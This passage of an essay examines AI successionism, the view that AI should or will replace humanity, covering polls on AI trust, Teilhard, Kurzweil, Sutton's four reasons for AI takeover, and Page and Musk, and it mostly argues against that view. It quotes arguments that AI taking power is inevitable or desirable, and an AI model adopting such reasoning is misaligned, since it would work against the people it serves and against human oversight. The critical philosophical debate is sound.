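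These explanations fit the recent changes in opinion better than belief in human superiority does. In Pew Research Center's surveys, most recently *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed close to that since. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI cooled again in 2026 on several of its measures, most of all among young adults. Beliefs about humanity's place in nature rarely change that fast, but news about AI and jobs can. Belief in human superiority could still explain why some people were more doubtful about AI than others to begin with.

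Of the explanations for people's doubts about AI, experience of its mistakes relates most directly to its ability. AI systems sometimes invent facts and sources, as the one in Cun's experiment did, and anyone who has caught a chatbot doing this has good reason to doubt it. In YouGov's spring survey, 47% of people trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45% trusted it not much or not at all.

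But doubts about AI don't seem to come mainly from seeing its mistakes. People who use AI a lot see the most mistakes, yet in YouGov's July poll they were more likely than others to say that it is better than humans at questions that require knowledge, complex reasoning or creativity. In an earlier YouGov poll (2025), 85% of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. These polls don't prove that using AI removes doubts, since people who find it useless probably stop using it. Some doubters may also be judging by older systems, or by a single bad answer they saw years ago.

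Quinnipiac's March poll asked about an AI tool for reading medical scans that had proved more accurate than people. Most Americans still wanted a human involved, so fear of errors can't fully explain that preference.

That could mean people consider human judgement superior whatever the evidence, but it could also be sensible. A doctor can notice a mistake that the tool missed, explain the result to a frightened patient and take responsibility if something goes wrong. Pollsters could learn more by offering people a second, independent AI system in place of the doctor. Those who accepted it would mainly want a second opinion. Those who still insisted on a person might believe human judgement is superior or want someone to hold responsible.

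## Why do some people see AI as the next stage of evolution?

Some of the people most confident that machines will surpass humans still picture evolution as a ladder. They no longer put human intelligence on the top rung, but add one above it for machines. This places humans roughly where the medieval chain of being had them, below more intelligent beings.

People who want AI to succeed humanity, even if humans die out as a result, are called AI successionists. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls their view "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Samuel, in Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, thinks the view is no longer fringe, because people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since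 one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool.

### From the Omega Point to the Singularity

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist, described evolution as an ascent in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, soon after his death. He thought matter tends to become more complex and, as it does, more conscious. In his view, humans brought thought into the world, and their minds would eventually unite in the Omega Point, which he identified with God. He called humanity "the arrow pointing the way" to this union. Teilhard therefore expected evolution to continue beyond present-day humans, but to reach its end through the human line.

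Teilhard followed the growth of nervous systems to find a direction among the many branches of life, then took that growth as proof that evolution has a direction. But anyone who measures evolution by brains will find that it leads to the animals with the most complex brains. The naturalists who drew humans on the trunk of the tree of life reasoned in much the same way.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw machines, rather than Teilhard's united human minds, as the next stage of evolution. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that robots would carry on human culture without human genes and improve far faster than living things can. He compared them to grown children who would leave to seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away".

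Comparing robots to humanity's children makes human extinction sound gentle, but parents die because their bodies age, not because their children replace them. Alpheus Hyatt thought that species age too, but biologists abandoned that idea along with the rest of orthogenesis. If humans died out after building robots, the cause would have to be something other than old age.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the first four, information builds up in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. People merge with their technology in the fifth, and intelligence spreads through the cosmos in the sixth. He wrote that evolution "moves inexorably" towards a conception of God without ever reaching it.

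Kurzweil supported this with a graph of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps keep getting shorter. But lists of milestones tend to show this pattern whatever happened, because people record recent events in more detail. If each milestone is half as long ago as the one before, a list that starts 4 billion years ago needs only 27 more entries to reach the past 30 years. Someone who made a list the same way in 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500. Kurzweil answered this criticism by combining 15 lists made by other people, but those people were also looking back from modern times.

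Kurzweil expects people to become the next stage of evolution rather than be replaced by it. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the word "successionism" obscures how many technologists hold this view. These technologists reject being replaced by AI but want transformed versions of themselves to take over from our species.

The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that an interviewer asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for some time before saying it should, then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

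A separate dispute is about who should govern. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give ultimate control to an all-powerful AI. Someone could hold this belief because she expects such an AI to look after humans well, so holding it doesn't imply wanting humans replaced.

### Sutton's four stages

The most eminent scientist now arguing for succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will take over:

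1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. None of them depends on a trend in evolution, so someone who agrees with Gould that life has no direction could accept them too. The first is less decisive than it looks, because countries can limit a technology without a world government, as they did when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to limit, since anyone who broke the agreement could gain a lot.

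The fourth reason is plausible for large differences in intelligence, since the survival of chimpanzees now depends more on human decisions than on their own. It's less convincing for small differences, because the most intelligent people don't usually run countries. It also holds only if intelligent machines would seek power or people would give it to them.

Sutton then asked listeners to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". From that point of view, he sees four great stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now designed things that can themselves design. He said "we should be proud" of bringing about this transition.

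Sutton's four stages look like a single ascent partly because he left so much out. Most of the matter in the universe has never become part of a planet or a living thing, and stars produce black holes as well as planets. His sequence follows the path to AI and omits the side branches, just as museum displays of horse evolution once showed only the path to the modern horse. It also ends with the technology he has spent his career developing.

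### What "next" and "natural" leave out

The evolutionary argument for succession is that evolution produces ever greater intelligence and AI continues that process, so it is natural or good for AI to replace us. Sutton's four reasons don't depend on this argument.

The first step is true only in a weak sense. The maximum level of intelligence has risen, but this can happen without a general push towards intelligence, and biologists have found no such push. The past rise therefore doesn't mean that the maximum will keep rising.

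The second step uses "evolution" in more than one sense. Natural selection acts on living things that reproduce, while engineers design AI systems, train them and choose which to release. Sutton stresses this difference when he describes the coming change as one from replication to design. Dust turning into stars is "evolution" only in the sense that one thing follows another, because dust doesn't reproduce either. AI could continue cultural evolution, but that wouldn't make it a higher stage of biological evolution.

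*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, uses a story to illustrate the difference between evolving into a new species and being replaced by one. Our ape ancestors gradually became us. By contrast, the chimpanzees in the story raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be admirable, but the chimpanzees would not have evolved into them.

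The third step turns a description into a value judgement. Max Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0*, as quoted by Slashdot, that the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Evidence about the past might bear on whether the step is natural, but it can't show that the step is desirable. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals slip from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Thomas Henry Huxley applied the point to evolution in 1893, saying that moral progress depends "not on imitating the cosmic process" but on combating it.

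Sutton (2026) makes the same move in the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk given at UCLA in February 2026. Sutton suggests that we can see AI as the universe's inevitable next major step. If so, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This follows only if the universe's inevitable steps are always good. Nobody thinks we should take pride in the Sun swelling and scorching Earth in a few billion years, though that is also an inevitable step in the universe's development.

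BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports another version of Sutton's view, that creating intelligent machines is part of humans' role in the universe. The word "role" makes the value judgement harder to notice, because failing in one's role sounds like a fault. It sounded like one to participants in Lewry and colleagues' experiments with invented aliens. Sutton's statement is close to the aim claim, since it treats humans as the means and AI as the purpose.

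He could avoid the problem by arguing directly that succession would have good results. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as calling the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". But he told Patel that succession could also turn out badly. Patel replied that we would worry about handing power to future humans if we expected them to be Nazis, so kinship with our successors isn't enough. Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to give their children.

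Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. If there aren't, it's hard to see how he can call succession a success from the universe's point of view. He also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. A takeover would not be voluntary now, since nearly three quarters of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll were worried that AI could threaten human survival.

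### Pride and relief

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests why the idea might appeal to people who expect powerful AI. They find its dangers painful to think about, especially if they are helping to build it, and a story in which our replacement is good news relieves the discomfort. He adds that people can assemble such a story from ideas already in circulation, such as a low opinion of humanity. Sutton did tell Patel that humanity's record was not "super good".

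The idea that machines are the next stage of the universe can also flatter the people who believe it. If they are right, whoever builds those machines is taking part in one of the most important events in the universe's history. Freud thought science had wounded human pride by showing that we are not at the centre of the universe. Successionists think machines will surpass and replace us, but their view still lets us take pride in having created them.

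Kulveit offers a hypothesis, not an experimental result. People who welcome succession could equally say that their critics are protecting their pride, and neither explanation shows who is right.

### If machines could be happier than us

Other successionists rely less on cosmic progress than on the moral worth of future minds. Guillaume Verdon, one of the people Samuel describes, relies on cosmic progress. He founded a movement called effective accelerationism, which he calls a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. If the universe has no such drive, he loses his main reason for wanting AI to succeed humans.

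Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, compares consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humans carry it now, he argues, but AI might carry it much further and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine. He too talks of cosmic questions, but this argument would work even if evolution had no direction and humans were a fluke, because if conscious life is a rare accident, that may be all the more reason to spread it.

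Sutton sometimes also argues this way. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said our consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, called Page and Sutton's ambitions "playing dice with humanity's future".

Bengio's remark points to a serious difficulty, which is that nobody knows whether AI systems are or could be conscious. A machine might design spacecraft and prove theorems without feeling anything. If machines like that replaced us, our successors would have no conscious experience, however intelligent they were.

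If machines could be conscious and happy, that would be a reason to create them, but not to get rid of us. Faggella needs a further reason why humans and machines can't share a very large universe. One possible reason is that humans use resources that could support more minds. For example, the energy that supports one person might run a thousand equally happy digital minds, so replacing that person would seem to increase total happiness. But the same reasoning would also support killing one person to make room for two happier ones, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

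A gradual and voluntary replacement, in which people stopped having children, would avoid the killing. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes several positions philosophers take on extinction. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a painless and voluntary replacement would be acceptable. On "further-loss" views, humanity's absence can also be bad, because of everything people would have gone on to enjoy and achieve. Philosophers who hold such a view could still disagree about whether happy machines would make up for the loss. On "pro-extinctionist" views, our absence would be better than our continued existence.

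The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He may be right if they turn out to be conscious. But freeing slaves has never required their former owners to die out, so respecting AI doesn't require letting it replace humanity.

### "Speciesist"

In the best-known argument about succession, at one of Elon Musk's birthday parties, Musk warned that AI might replace humans entirely. Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist", someone who prefers humans to the digital life of the future, and Musk answered that he was pro-human. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* dates the party to 2013, following Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, while a Business Insider report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) dates it to Musk's 44th birthday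 in 2015.

Some of what we know about Page's views comes from Musk. According to Fortune (2023), Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible. He also said their disagreement was the reason OpenAI exists.

Musk now sounds closer to Page. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his August 2014 tweet hoping that we are "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

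Many readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, took Musk's comparison of humanity to a boot loader to mean that he is ready to replace humans with machines. One sentence isn't enough to show that, because a boot loader doesn't have to be deleted after it has done its job. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk has continued to warn about the risks of AI.

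The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to describe prejudice against animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word. Singer objected that people give less weight to an animal's suffering than to equal human suffering just because of the animal's species. The same objection could apply to someone who ignored a conscious machine's suffering because it was made of silicon.

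A person can want humanity to survive without favoring humans over other minds. Someone who gave equal weight to every mind's interests would still have to count those of more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living, and that is a strong argument against a violent AI takeover. The charge of speciesism is harder to answer when nobody gets hurt and a person prefers a future with human descendants to one with happier machines.

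The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this sort of preference in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study us carefully and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought a human asked to help them could reasonably reply, "Which side are you on?"

Williams thought that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant in themselves. We care about human life because we are human, and he saw no need for a further justification. If Williams was right, then when Sutton invites us to take the point of view of the universe, he is inviting us to adopt his own values.

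Racists also appeal to loyalty when they ask people which side they are on, so loyalty needs limits. A father may save his own child from a fire before other people's, but he may not set fire to his neighbour's house to keep his child warm. Similarly, loyalty to humanity might justify not building a successor, since minds that never exist have no interests to harm, but it wouldn't justify cruelty to conscious machines that people had already built.

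*Why I am not a successionist* takes a similar position. Its author would prefer our actual descendants to spread across the planets, even if more slowly and with less total happiness than an AI successor. Someone could hold this preference about who inherits the future while believing that humans evolved by accident and that machines will be more intelligent.

The essay makes an exception for a world in which human extinction is almost certain, where it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. The ethicists Lavazza and Vilaça have considered a similar idea, in which humanoid robots could preserve something of human value after we were gone. A person can want such a backup without thinking machines are superior to humans.
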